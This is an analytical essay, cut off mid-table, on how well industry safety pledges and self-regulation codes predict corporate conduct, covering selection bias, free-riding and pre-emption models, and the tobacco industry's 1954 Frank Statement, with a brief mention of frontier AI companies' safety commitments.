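# Industry safety pledges and self-regulation codes as predictors of corporate conduct

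## What a safety pledge is and how to judge one

A safety pledge is a public promise by a company or an industry to act in a stated way that no law required at the time. The tobacco, chemical, nuclear power, timber and, most recently, artificial intelligence industries have made such pledges, usually after an accident or a scientific finding turned public opinion against them. Pledges are a form of what lawyers and economists call industry self-regulation, in which companies rather than governments write the rules and sometimes enforce them. A legislator deciding whether to pass a law, or an insurer setting a premium, would want to know how well a pledge predicts what the company will do.

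A code is a written set of practices that members of an industry body agree to follow. A signatory is a company that has made a pledge or joined a code. Lawyers use "code" more loosely. Terry (2022), in *The Unusual Place of Industry Codes of Conduct in the Regulatory Framework*, notes that "industry code of conduct" has no settled meaning and that people apply it to everything from pure self-regulation to explicit government rules.

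Codes differ a good deal in who checks them. Some require a third-party audit, done by a body that is neither the company nor its trade association, but even a fully independent audit can reveal little about safety. According to Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice*, the National Association of Chemical Distributors, a US trade body, voted in 1998 to make its members admit auditors from an outside firm. Those auditors could confirm that a distributor had a written procedure for unloading hazardous chemicals from trucks, but not that its workers followed it. A group of chemical manufacturers paid for a separate inspection to find out how the unloading was actually done.

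A sanction is a penalty a signatory faces for failing to comply, such as a fine, expulsion, a higher insurance premium or lost sales. A distributors' association expelled nine companies that refused an on-site audit, but it would not publish their names, which made the penalty much weaker.

Some codes have a government backstop, meaning a public regulator that can act if self-regulation fails. This arrangement is increasingly called "co-regulation", according to *The Possibilities and Limits of Self-regulation*. Companies do consider the prospect of regulation. In a European Commission survey cited in Harrison's *Challenges in Evaluating Voluntary Environmental Programs*, roughly two thirds of industry respondents said the most important benefit of voluntary environmental agreements was the chance to avoid or postpone regulation.

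### Four forms of promise

The simplest safety pledge is a one-off statement published by a company or group of companies. It requires no membership or inspections, so only journalists, critics and courts can hold the companies to it. According to *TIRC Announced*, a document in the tobacco industry's archives, 14 tobacco companies and trade associations sponsored a full-page advertisement, the "Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", in more than 400 American newspapers on 4 January 1954. It followed press reports of experiments on mice that had publicised the theory that smoking causes cancer. In the text that PBS reproduces, the sponsors promised to support research into smoking and health, and called their customers' health a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business".

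A membership code binds the members of a trade association. The association writes the practices and decides how closely to check them, but it depends on its members' dues, and a member that dislikes the pressure can resign. The main American association of chemical manufacturers made its code, Responsible Care, a condition of membership in 1989, five years after a chemical release at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people. Its members promised to go beyond the law in preventing pollution, overseeing distributors and dealing with the communities around their plants.

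An inspecting institute is a separate body, funded by the industry, whose own technical staff inspect plants against a common standard. American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. They pledged to meet its standards and open their plants to its inspectors.

A product certificate is a promise about goods. In forestry, an auditor checks the forest, the buyer sees a label on the wood, and a producer that fails the audit loses the label and perhaps some sales. Environmental groups, timber traders and others founded the Forest Stewardship Council in 1993, after governments at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro failed to agree on a binding forest treaty. The council promised buyers that labelled wood came from responsibly managed forests. The American Forest & Paper Association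 responded in 1994 with its own scheme, the Sustainable Forestry Initiative, after polls showed that about 55% of respondents believed the industry did not practise sustainable forestry.

Safety promises are much more recent among frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. In July 2023, eight months after the release of ChatGPT, seven companies promised the White House that they would test their models for dangers before releasing them. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, policies that state which model capabilities a developer treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them.

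### Compliance, effect and forecast

People who ask whether pledges "work" may be asking any of several questions, and a good answer to one may not answer another.

One question is whether signatories complied, meaning that they did what the pledge said, for whatever reason. This can be hard to judge because pledges can be vague and data are often missing. Responsible Care's distribution code, for instance, asked companies for risk reduction measures "appropriate to the risk level", and each company judged for itself what was appropriate. Harrison reports a European Commission study of 137 voluntary agreements, of which 118 did not oblige firms to report the results of their compliance monitoring and 47 did not require any monitoring.

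Even a well-documented compliance rate means little unless one knows how demanding the promise was. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) illustrates this point about treaties with a story about school orchestras. A school board member counts wrong notes at concerts in two districts, one of which has cut rehearsals by 75%. She hears few mistakes in either and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money, but the orchestra that rehearses less may have switched to easier pieces. States likewise choose which treaties to sign, and they seldom negotiate ones they expect to break. The paper therefore proposes measuring a treaty's depth, which is how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. For a corporate pledge, the equivalent of a difficult piece is a costly test, an occasion when keeping the pledge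 would require the company to give up money, time or market position. A company's conduct in one such test may be stronger evidence than ten years of compliance without one.

A pledge can also be judged by its effect, which is the difference between what signatories did and what they would have done without it. Nobody can observe what they would have done, so researchers need a baseline to stand in for it. Harrison sets out three candidates: conduct in some earlier year, conduct as it would have developed with no programme, and conduct under an alternative policy such as regulation. Companies and agencies usually report against an earlier year because it is easy. The no-programme baseline is the one that matches the definition of an effect. A legislator choosing between a pledge and a law should use the comparison with regulation, which is the hardest to make.

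Knowing that a firm signed a pledge can improve a forecast of its conduct even if signing changed nobody's behaviour. If only careful firms sign, for example, an inspector could use the list of signatories to decide which plants to visit first. The same list would not help a legislator who hoped the pledge would make careless firms careful.

### Twenty firms

A hypothetical industry has 20 firms and a safety standard that no law requires them to meet. Ten firms sign a pledge to meet it. A year later, an outside auditor visits all 20.

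| | Met the standard | Did not meet it | Share that met it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 signatories | 8 | 2 | 80% |
| 10 non-signatories | 7 | 3 | 70% |
| All 20 firms | 15 | 5 | 75% |

The industry's press release would accurately give the compliance rate among signatories as 80%. A forecaster who knew only that a firm belonged to this industry would already have put its chance of meeting the standard at 75%, so learning that it had signed raises the forecast by five points. If the forecaster had to answer yes or no for each firm, knowing which firms had signed would not change any answer, since "yes" is the better guess for both signatories and non-signatories. Knowing who signed reduces the average squared error of the percentage forecasts only from 0.1875 to 0.185. The difference between the two groups amounts to one firm, which could easily be luck.

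Now suppose the auditor had also visited the year before and found the same eight signatories already meeting the standard. If they would have kept meeting it without the pledge, the pledge had no effect, even though compliance is still 80% and the forecast still rises from 75% to 80%.

A before-and-after comparison would miss a pledge's real effect in two cases. The pledge might work by stopping firms from slipping back into worse conduct, or firms might have improved their conduct the year before in order to qualify to sign.

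### Selection bias

It is tempting to read the ten-point gap between signatories and non-signatories as the effect of the pledge. That would be right only if the signatories, had they not signed, would have behaved like the firms that stayed out. Selection bias is the error that arises when the firms that join a code already differed from those that did not. If *c* is the share of signatories that would have met the standard without the pledge, the gap splits into two parts:

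80% − 70% = (80% − *c*) + (*c* − 70%)

The first bracket is the effect of the pledge and the second is the selection bias. The auditor's visit gives the value of the left-hand side but no information about *c*, so very different histories fit the same data.

| Signatories that would have met the standard anyway | Effect of the pledge | Selection bias | Gap the auditor sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 0 points | +10 points | 10 points |
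| 7 of 10 | +10 points | 0 points | 10 points |
| 4 of 10 | +40 points | −30 points | 10 points |

People tend to forget the last row. If firms with poor records join, perhaps because they have the most to gain from a better reputation, comparing signatories with non-signatories understates the pledge's effect. If eight of the non-signatories had also met the standard, signing would not have predicted whether a firm complied, even though the pledge had doubled compliance among signatories.

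The bias could plausibly run in either direction, so its direction has to be worked out case by case. Harrison argues that voluntary programmes attract firms already inclined to do what the programme asks. Coglianese and Nash (2016), in *Motivating Without Mandates*, report that firms joining voluntary environmental programmes tend to be larger, release more toxic material and face more regulation than those that stay out.

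In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency's 33/50 programme invited companies to pledge cuts in their releases of 17 toxic chemicals, with a national goal of a 50% reduction from 1988 levels by 1995. Releases fell by 55%, and the agency was among those that cited the programme as a success. But Harrison points out that more than a quarter of the fall happened before the programme began. Between 1990 and 1995 participants cut their releases by 55%, but non-participants cut theirs by 36%, and the extra 19 percentage points amounted to only 11% of all releases in 1990. Firms under heavy public pressure, which might have made deep cuts anyway, were also more likely to join, and an international treaty was already forcing two of the chemicals out of use. Harrison concludes that the programme probably prompted a reduction of less than 11%.

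Her calculation uses non-participants to estimate what participants would have done had they not joined. Researchers can improve the estimate by adjusting for size, past emissions and other measurable factors, but no database records how serious a manager is about safety. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, addressed this problem for countries that accepted Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty, which forbids certain currency restrictions. In the raw figures, signatories had restrictions in 26% of the yearly observations and non-signatories in 76%. But among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions had already dropped from 70% to 31% about four years before signature. After correcting statistically for unmeasured differences, von Stein concluded that the commitment itself did little to constrain countries.

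*The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) disputes the statistical method behind that conclusion and argues that a treaty can both screen its signatories and constrain them. The second point is sound and applies to companies too. Evidence that careful firms sign pledges does not prove that signing has no effect on them. The early drop is also hard to interpret, because the Fund urged countries to remove restrictions before signing, and some may have done so in order to qualify.

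### What each kind of evidence can answer

Internal company records are the best evidence of intent. A memo may show what executives knew when they signed a pledge and whether they meant to keep it, which emissions figures cannot show. But the memo will not show how common such intentions were in the rest of the industry, or what the company would have done without the pledge.

Inspection files and interviews show what inspectors looked for, how managers responded, and whether a bad finding had consequences. Researchers can use them to trace the steps from a finding to a repair, which can make it believable that a code changed conduct. Estimating how much conduct changed usually requires comparison with firms outside the code, and there are none when every firm in an industry has joined.

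Researchers usually estimate a pledge's effects with panel statistics, which follow the same plants over several years. They need data on both signatories and non-signatories from before and after the pledge, and some account of how the law changed over that time. Harrison gives an example from Canada's public register of pollutant releases, which many people credited with shaming firms into voluntary cuts. On-site releases from plants that reported every year from 1993 to 1998 fell by 37%. When she and a colleague excluded the pulp and paper industry and one Quebec plant, all of which had faced new regulation or enforcement, the remaining releases had risen by 7%.

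Scorecards, in which outsiders grade companies on what they have published, measure disclosure. They are enough to check whether a company issued a document it promised, and they allow quick comparison across firms. They don't measure whether the published account matches what happens inside the company. Coglianese and Nash cite research on a US government register of voluntary greenhouse gas cuts, where participants selectively reported reductions while their emissions rose.

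## What economic theory predicts about pledges

A company that keeps a costly pledge spends money that its rivals can save, so economists ask what it gets in return. Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, expects altruism to be rare because shareholders can dismiss a manager who gives profits away and cheaper rivals can take the company's customers. He suggests that the company may instead benefit because good conduct helps it avoid lawsuits, boycotts and regulations.

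Much of the return on a company's safety efforts goes to its competitors. Outsiders can seldom tell which companies run their plants well, so activists may target a company because it is large and visible, and a legislature may regulate careful and careless firms alike. These companies share a reputation, which one company's failure damages for all of them. After the Bhopal disaster, investors marked down the shares of other chemical companies along with those of Union Carbide, the plant's owner. Barnett and King later used share prices to study how far one firm's accidents hurt the rest.

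### Free riding

Suppose an industry has ten firms and a safety code. Each firm that follows the code spends 5 and adds 12 to the value of the industry's reputation, a gain all ten share equally. A firm that complies gets back only 1.2 of the 12 it creates. Complying leaves it 3.8 worse off whatever the other nine do, so it does not comply. Yet if all ten complied, each would gain 12 and be 7 better off after paying its own costs. A firm could do better still by free riding, which means benefiting from the reputation the code earns for everyone without paying to follow it. If the other nine complied, it would gain 10.8 at no cost.

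In an industry of two, a firm gets back 6 and complies without outside pressure. In an industry of three, its share falls to 4 and it does not comply. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that large groups generally need sanctions for this reason, but that one member may have so much at stake that it will pay for a common benefit alone. If one of the ten firms held half of the industry's reputation value, it too would get back 6. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, give DuPont as an example from chemicals. They think a familiar brand such as Clorox also gives a company more to lose, whereas few people thought of General Electric as a chemical company, though it made chemicals on a large scale.

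Audits and penalties can change the decision in the industry of ten. If an audit catches half of all violations and each violator it catches pays a penalty *F*, a firm that ignores the code expects to lose 0.5*F*. It complies only if 1.2 + 0.5*F* is at least 5, so *F* must be at least 7.6. For any number of firms *n* and any chance of detection *p*, the condition is:

12/*n* + *pF* ≥ 5

| Firms in the industry | Penalty needed if audits catch half of violations | Penalty needed if audits catch one in ten |
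|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 10 |
| 10 | 7.6 | 38 |
| 100 | 9.8 | 48.8 |

Increasing the number of firms from ten to a hundred raises the necessary penalty by less than a third, while replacing a good audit with a poor one multiplies it by five.

Trade associations have trouble imposing penalties of this size. New England lobstermen have cut the buoys from the traps of neighbours who overfished, and the Maghribi merchants of the eleventh-century Mediterranean ostracised traders who broke their code. Lenox points out that modern companies can do neither, since the law protects a rival's property and forbids collective boycotts. Robert Pitofsky of the US Federal Trade Commission viewed industry codes fairly favourably, but warned in *Self-Regulation and Antitrust* that courts would not accept as self-regulation an effort to exclude innovative rivals.

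An association can still expel a member, or fine one that agrees to pay. But a member can resign to avoid a penalty, so no penalty can exceed what membership is worth to it. In the example, outsiders benefit from the shared reputation as much as members do, so a member would lose nothing by being expelled. If the association needs a penalty of 7.6, it has to offer members something worth at least 7.6 that outsiders cannot get.

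Audits also cost money. McEvoy and Stranlund (2007), in *Costly Enforcement of Voluntary Environmental Agreements with Industries*, argued that no earlier theorist had dealt rigorously with the need to enforce voluntary agreements. The ten firms would each pay up to 7 for a system that made everyone comply. If it cost each firm more than that, they would be better off with no code.

### Why the worst performers may join first

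Members-only benefits give firms a reason to stay, but some firms value them more than others. Lenox observes that a member sued after an accident can point to the code as evidence of due diligence, even if its environmental record is below average. King and Lenox describe membership as a smoke screen that makes firms look alike, and as a form of insurance. Insurance is worth most to the firms most likely to need it. Poor performers may also learn more from an association's advice because they have not yet made the easy improvements.

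Suppose a lawsuit costs a firm 100, membership in a code halves the damages, and dues are 2 a year. A careful firm with a 2% yearly chance of a lawsuit would save an average of 1 a year by joining, which is less than the dues, so it stays out. A careless firm with a 10% chance would save 5, so it joins. Economists call it adverse selection when a scheme attracts the firms with the worst records because outsiders cannot tell them apart from the rest. A forecaster who learns that a firm has joined this code should expect worse conduct from it than they did before.

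Membership may also make a careless firm less careful, a problem known as moral hazard. Suppose a lawsuit would cost the firm 100 in damages outside the code but only 50 as a member, and that spending 6 on safety would cut its chance of being sued from 10% to 2%. The firm would spend the money outside the code, where it saves 8 in expected damages, but not as a member, when it saves only 4.

Lenox proposes monitoring members and expelling those that fail to comply. If the association required members to spend 6, the careless firm would have to improve its safety or lose its insurance. The careful firm would still have no reason to join unless customers or regulators began to treat members better. Expulsion can help with this, because membership signals good conduct only if outsiders have reason to believe that careless firms cannot remain members.

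Without such enforcement, a list of signatories will include both firms that comply, which Lenox calls "leaders", and "laggards" that do not. Some non-signatories ignore the standard, but others, his "loners", meet it without joining and may prefer not to be listed with the laggards.

### Why a few firms may comply for all

The free-riding example suggests that no firm in a large industry will comply without a penalty, but the prospect of a law can lead some to comply. Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, analyse an industry whose regulator caps total emissions and promises to tax every firm if the industry exceeds the cap.

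The simplest case has two identical firms. Each earns 100 − (10 − *e*)², where *e* is its emissions, so each would choose to emit 10 units and earn 100. The regulator wants total emissions of 16. A tax of 4 per unit would lead each firm to emit 8 and earn 96 before tax and 64 after. If both firms volunteer to cut emissions, each emits 8 and keeps the 96. If only one volunteers, it must cut its emissions to 6 to bring the total down to 16.

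| | Firm B volunteers | Firm B does not |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A volunteers | A earns 96, B earns 96 | A earns 84, B earns 100 |
| Firm A does not | A earns 100, B earns 84 | A earns 64, B earns 64 |

If B volunteers, A earns 100 by doing nothing and 96 by volunteering, so it prefers to do nothing. If B does nothing, A earns 84 by volunteering and 64 by doing nothing, so it prefers to volunteer. In each stable outcome, one firm makes all the cuts and the other free-rides. The industry meets the cap, but the two firms together earn 184, against 192 before tax if they had split the work, because one firm has made expensive deep cuts while the other has passed up cheap ones.

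Dawson and Segerson prove that the same pattern holds for any number of identical firms, provided that the effects on prices are small. The number of volunteers is the smallest for which volunteering is more profitable than paying the tax. With ten firms, the same profit formula and a cap of 80 units, that number is four. Each of the four cuts its emissions by 5 and earns 75, while the other six earn 100. If one of the four left, the remaining three would have to cut so much that they would earn less than the 64 they would earn under the tax. They would stop volunteering, the tax would take effect, and the firm that left would earn 64 instead of 75. A fifth firm has no reason to join, since it would earn 84 instead of 100.

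In a second stable outcome, nobody volunteers. None of the ten firms could meet the cap alone, so none gains by going first. All ten would be better off with four volunteers than with the tax, so Dawson and Segerson think firms might be expected to reach the outcome with four volunteers. They do not model how the firms agree on which four volunteer. A trade association could plausibly help them agree.

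The threat also has to be credible. If the ten firms thought a failed pledge had only a 50% chance of leading to the tax, they would earn 82 each on average after a failure. Four volunteers would earn only 75 each, so the pledge would need five, who would earn 84 each. If the firms put the chance of the tax below about one in nine, they would rather risk it than volunteer, even if all ten shared the work equally. Over part of this range of probabilities, a weaker threat means that more volunteers are needed, so a long list of volunteers is poor evidence of a strong pledge.

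Dawson and Segerson cite a 1997 survey in which the European Environment Agency found a good deal of free riding by small and medium-sized firms in agreements made through trade associations. The agency thought this might do little environmental harm but could make the agreements unstable. Their model fits that description, although it assumes that all firms are the same size. *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation* examines whether firms join for a benefit reserved to members or to preserve a generally useful institution, and reports ten years of chemical industry data consistent with the second motive.

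### Pre-emption

In Dawson and Segerson's model the regulator announces the target, but more often an industry has to guess how much will satisfy its critics. Pre-emption means self-regulating just enough to remove the demand for a law. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models it as a contest in which firms first choose how much pollution to cut. Consumers see the cuts and decide whether organising and lobbying is worth the cost. If they go ahead, a political fight determines what the law will require.

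Suppose the public values each unit of pollution cut at 3, a law would require cuts of 10 units, and getting the law passed would cost the public 12. Each unit cut costs the industry 1. If the industry does nothing, the law is worth 30 to the public and costs 12 to pass, so the public lobbies for it. If the industry voluntarily cuts 6 units, the law would add only 4 more, worth 12, so the public gains nothing by lobbying. The industry therefore stops at 6, spending 6 instead of 10 and avoiding the cost of lobbying against the law.

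The public is no worse off in this example. With a law it gets 30 less the 12 it spends on lobbying, and with the pledge it gets 6 units of pollution reduction worth 3 each, so it ends up with 18 either way. The pledge leaves in place four units of pollution that the law would have removed. The gain comes from avoiding a costly political fight. In *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (2003), published in the magazine *Regulation*, Lyon defends the result by pointing out that citizens who find the industry's efforts inadequate can still use the money they saved to press for a law.

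The industry has to do more when its opponents can organise more easily. If lobbying cost the public 3, the industry would have to cut 9 units. If it cost 18, the industry would have to cut only 4, and at 30 or more it would not have to cut at all. Maxwell and colleagues tested this prediction with state-level data on toxic releases, using increases in the membership of conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation. Firms reduced their releases as the threat increased. The finding supports the model, but group membership is an imperfect measure. A state where more people join conservation groups may also have tougher inspectors or more demanding customers, and either could lead firms to cut pollution even if they weren't trying to pre-empt a law.

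A more serious difficulty in applying the model to pledges is that it assumes consumers see what firms have done. If the public had believed a promise of 6 units and the industry had delivered 2, the public would have received 6 instead of 18, and the industry would have avoided the law at a third of the cost. An industry whose conduct outsiders cannot check may therefore find it cheapest to pre-empt regulation with a promise alone.

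Self-regulating to pre-empt a law can also backfire. Lyon and Maxwell (2016), in *Self-Regulation and Regulatory Discretion*, show that if a law passes anyway, regulators may demand more from the firms that have revealed how much they can do. A company that expects this may do less voluntarily.

Some companies make voluntary pledges because they want a law. In March 1988, after new evidence that chlorofluorocarbons were destroying the ozone layer, DuPont offered to stop making them by 1999. By June 1990, governments had agreed to end production by 2000. DuPont led the industry in developing substitutes, and Lyon calls it the largest beneficiary of the ban. He argues that regulators learned more about the cost of a ban from DuPont's offer than they could have from lobbying. This kind of pledge should be fairly reliable because the company profits from keeping it.

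Lyon expects much less from voluntary programmes that governments set up after failing to pass a law. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed an energy tax but abandoned it by June after fierce opposition. Its climate plan later that year relied on subsidies and voluntary programmes. Participants received free advice, but joining could no longer help them avoid a tax. Lyon adds that firms have more reason to fight the original law if they expect such a programme to follow.

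### The institutional view

All these models treat a firm's costs and aims as fixed. Institutional theorists, who study how organisations take on the habits and values of those around them, think this leaves out much of what an industry association does. Gunningham and Rees (1997), in *Industry Self-Regulation*, argue that economics concentrates on individual behaviour and neglects groups. They believe that an industry can develop its own morality and self-regulation can work in at least some settings.

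King and Lenox describe how a code might change conduct without formal penalties, though they doubt that informal influence is enough. Executives may fear being shown to lag behind in front of other chief executives, even in private. Managers who work with a code for years may come to see its aims as part of their job. Firms may also copy methods that have worked for others. A board member of the trade body behind Responsible Care described its approach as "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The body held thousands of meetings a year at which all this could happen.

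The best argument for the institutional view is that these influences can change the numbers in the free-riding example. If a firm learned at a meeting how to follow the code for 1 instead of 5, its return of 1.2 would be enough for it to comply without a penalty. Some evidence suggests that firms overlook such savings. Lyon reports that the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, worked with Dow Chemical to cut toxic emissions at its plant in Midland, Michigan, by 37% and saved the company $5.6 million a year. The group then invited 65 other firms to try something similar, and none accepted. Dow's savings may have been unusual, or managers may have ignored good advice from an environmental group that they would have taken from a competitor.

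The main objection is that meetings and advice work best where compliance is cheap or profitable, and help less when keeping a promise means closing a unit or delaying a product. Shame may motivate compliance in those cases, but only if colleagues know who is failing, and members of Responsible Care originally assessed themselves. A company can also adopt the vocabulary of a code without changing its plants. Gunningham himself had identified collective action problems in Responsible Care in an earlier report, *Policing Pollution* (1994), and proposed a different approach to regulating the industry.

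Members of a code without penalties should improve faster than non-members if norms and learning are strong enough, and more slowly if opportunism outweighs them. King and Lenox tested both predictions on American chemical plants, and their results favoured the second.

### Predictions

The theories imply the following, with the institutional view dissenting mainly on sanctions:

- Firms are more likely to keep a pledge in an industry with few members, or with one or two companies that have most of the reputation to lose. In larger industries some firms will comply while smaller or less visible ones ride free.
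- Codes without outside audits will attract firms with poor records, and members will do no better than non-members. An audit that rarely detects violations will help little unless the penalty is very large.
- Compliance will rise with the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection, and expulsion will deter only firms that value membership. Institutional theorists expect peer pressure and shared know-how to improve conduct even where there is no formal sanction.
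- Firms will do more when a law is likely and their critics are well organised, and they will stop short of what the law would require. When the threat recedes, they will drop the most expensive promises first.

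## Company records: the tobacco industry's 1954 Frank Statement

The Frank Statement provided for no audit and no penalty, so economic theory gives little reason to expect that the companies would keep its promises. It is unusually useful as evidence because courts later forced its sponsors to hand over their files. Gottlieb, Sweda and Guardino (2005), in *The United States Government's Racketeering Lawsuit against the Cigarette Industry*, report that the parties to one case produced tens of millions of documents before trial. In a 2002 *Tobacco Control* article, Cummings, Morley and Hyland used such files to compare the statement's promises with the companies' conduct.

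### How the statement came about

Cigarette makers had sold their brands on health since the early 1930s, with slogans such as "Not a cough in a carload". *Decision and Aftermath* (Pontius, 1966), a thesis on cigarette advertising, describes how these claims hurt the companies once magazines began to report research on smoking and cancer. A company that advertised its brand as free of harmful ingredients implied that other brands contained them. Annual sales had risen for twenty years without a break, but Americans smoked 1.64% fewer cigarettes in April 1953 than in April 1952, and by July the fall had reached 11.19%.

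Late in 1953, Ernst Wynder and his colleagues reported that painting tar from cigarette smoke on the skin of mice caused cancers. Most of the earlier evidence came from statistical comparisons of smokers and non-smokers, so the companies could attribute the higher cancer rate among smokers to some other difference between the groups. The mouse experiments were evidence that something in the smoke itself caused cancer.

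On 14 December 1953 Paul Hahn, the president of American Tobacco, brought the heads of the largest companies together at the Plaza Hotel in New York to meet the public relations firm Hill and Knowlton. The companies set up their joint research committee as a result, according to *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*, an entry on TobaccoTactics, a website critical of the industry. A document from the firm's files that year described the task: "There is only one problem—confidence, and how to establish it". The advertisement appeared three weeks after the meeting and reached an estimated 43 million people in 258 cities.

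### What the sponsors promised

The text reproduced in *Jan. 4, 1954: TIRC Announced* mixes promises with statements of belief. Outsiders could check some of them much more easily than others.

| What the sponsors said | Who could check it at the time |
|---|---|
| They would set up a Tobacco Industry Research Committee | Anyone |
| They would support research "into all phases of tobacco use and health" | Scientists with a list of the grants |
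| This money would come on top of what each company already spent | Only the companies |
| A scientist of "unimpeachable integrity and national repute" would direct the research | Other scientists |
| An advisory board of scientists "disinterested in the cigarette industry" would guide it | Anyone who knew the members' names, but only the committee knew what it paid them |
| They would "cooperate closely" with those who protect public health | Health officials, over several years |
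| They put people's health above every other business consideration | Only the companies, until health and sales conflicted |
| They believed their products were "not injurious to health" | Only the companies |

The promises that outsiders could easily check were also cheap to keep. A committee with a respected director cost the companies little, but putting health above sales could have lost them most of their business.

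The sponsors set no budget or deadline. They did not promise to publish the research findings or say what they would do if the findings went against them. Industry figures went further in speeches and interviews. In 1954 George Weissman, a vice president of Philip Morris, said the company would "stop business tomorrow" if it knew it was selling a harmful product. In 1955 the television journalist Edward R. Murrow asked Clarence Cook Little, the committee's scientific director, what would happen if research found a cancer-causing agent in cigarettes. Little said the committee would publish the finding at once and that efforts to remove the substance would follow. Both promises were easier to test than the advertisement because they specified what would happen if harm was found.

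Smokers had little prospect of enforcing the advertisement in court. The *Corrected Post-Trial Brief of Joint Defendants* (2005), filed by Philip Morris USA and other tobacco companies, cites a 1999 federal ruling that the Frank Statement imposed no special duty on them. The court reasoned that advertising to the general public does not create such a duty.

### The research committee

Hill and Knowlton ran the committee, whose offices were one floor below the firm's own in the Empire State Building. It was renamed the Council for Tobacco Research in March 1964. The tobacco companies selected the scientific advisory board that decided which grants to award. Cummings and colleagues note that none of the board's initial members was known to favour the view that cigarettes cause disease. Two members, Richard Bing and Hans Meier, received grants from the committee in every year they served. In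 1977 the president of American Tobacco complained that the council had one person acting as both scientific director and "quasi-grantee", which he thought hardly compatible with an independent programme.

In 1959 Little listed the committee's research areas as heredity, infection, nutrition, hormones, nervous strain and environmental factors. When he testified in a smoker's lawsuit the next year, he said the committee had not studied tobacco smoke because nobody had proved it to be carcinogenic. This reasoning was circular, since the companies had set up the committee to find out whether smoking was harmful. Little also refused to fund animal experiments, which he considered relevant only to animals, and the committee sponsored no epidemiology.

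The council also ran a separate programme, Special Projects, from 1966 to 1990. In their brief, the companies acknowledged that they paid for these studies "for litigation and regulatory purposes" and that the advisory board had no role in approving them. They argued that the work was sound, that it had its own budget, and that they asked recipients to label it as a special project so that nobody would confuse it with the board's grants.

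Lawyers also took an interest in the board's grants. In 1978 the council's legal counsel advised against funding a study of how nicotine affects the central nervous system. Sheldon Sommers, a member of the board, protested in a letter that the organisation should be renamed the "Council for Legally Permitted Tobacco Research". He considered resigning, but stayed after the council funded the study two months later. The companies cited the episode as proof of the board's independence. The board did prevail, but the episode also shows that lawyers were vetting research topics, even though the public had been told that only disinterested scientists would guide the research.

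The council closed under the Master Settlement Agreement of 1998, in which the companies settled lawsuits brought by 46 states.

### The case that the companies kept their word

The companies told the court in 2005 that they had fulfilled every research pledge in the statement. Between 1954 and 1999 the council awarded 1,335 grants, totaling more than $300 million, to nearly 1,200 scientists at 300 institutions. These scientists produced at least 6,400 publications, mostly in peer-reviewed journals. They were free to report whatever they found, and some reported links between smoking and disease. The US Surgeon General's reports and a 1996 Food and Drug Administration document cited the council's research hundreds of times. The companies also pointed out that Allan Brandt, the historian who testified for the government, had conceded under cross-examination that the board always decided which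 grants to fund.

The council paid for two long-term studies in which a contractor, Microbiological Associates, exposed mice to cigarette smoke. In 1980 its board declined to fund a third, and the government alleged that the industry had cut off promising work. The government cited a 1979 memo in which a Philip Morris scientist, Thomas Osdene, complained that the programme's main mission seemed to be to prove that smoking causes cancer. The companies replied that there was no evidence the board had seen the memo, and that the first study had failed to produce lung cancer in the animals. The project's director, Carol Henry, agreed that the board could reasonably have expected another negative result.

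The council published the contractor's final report word for word in 1984, with a short foreword by Sommers. Richard Kouri, one of the scientists, later called the foreword "seriously misleading", though he conceded it was technically true. Two years after the report, the scientists wrote in a leading cancer journal that cigarette smoke was weakly carcinogenic in mouse lungs. The council paid for the time two of them spent on the article, which shows that the industry did not suppress every unwelcome result.

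The companies seem to have kept their most specific promises. They set up the committee, found a director and a board, and paid for real science. But the $300 million spent over 45 years averaged less than $7 million a year. Pollay and Dewhirst, in *The dark side of marketing seemingly “Light” cigarettes*, quote an estimate that cigarette advertising in selected media alone cost about $150 million in 1959.

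The choice of research subjects is a more serious problem. In a 1989 survey that Cummings and colleagues cite, only one in six of the council's grantees said their research had anything to do with understanding the relationship between smoking and health. Even an excellent paper on heredity or hormones might not address the question in the advertisement. People inside the industry had noticed this long before. TobaccoTactics quotes a 1958 document from the cigarette company Liggett & Myers that described the board's projects as, almost without exception, not directly related to smoking and lung cancer. In 1963 the law firm Covington & Burling described most of the research as diffuse and not designed to test the case against cigarettes.

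The companies answered that the research could be relevant even if executives and lawyers disliked it, and the Surgeon General's citations support the companies on this point. Their use of the results is harder to explain. Most of the scientists they funded believed that smoking caused serious and often fatal diseases, yet in four decades the council never acknowledged that smoking had been proved to cause any disease. Meanwhile, the industry advertised its research spending as a reason to consider the question unsettled. In 1970 the director of research at Philip Morris wrote of the council and the industry: "We are interested in evidence which we believe denies the allegation". Notes from a 1978 meeting show that company officials valued the council mainly for public relations.

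### What the companies wrote in private

Cummings and colleagues started with 116 documents that lawyers for Connecticut had collected for a 1998 lawsuit over the cost of treating smokers. They searched the industry's document websites for corroboration, using legal request codes, keywords and terms they found along the way. For three statements in the advertisement, on the safety of cigarettes, support for research and cooperation with health authorities, they compared what the industry said and did in public with its internal papers. The contrasts below come from their article.

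| Private statement | Public statement by the same company or the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying body |
|---|---|
| 1953: Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, reviewed 78 papers and wrote that clinical data "tend to confirm" a link between heavy, prolonged smoking and lung cancer | 1963: Reynolds told a schoolteacher that medical science had not established a direct causal link between smoking and any disease |
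| 1961: A Liggett & Myers memo listed cancer-causing, cancer-promoting and poisonous materials in cigarette tobacco | 1968: The Tobacco Institute said no scientific proof had been found that smoking was a health hazard |
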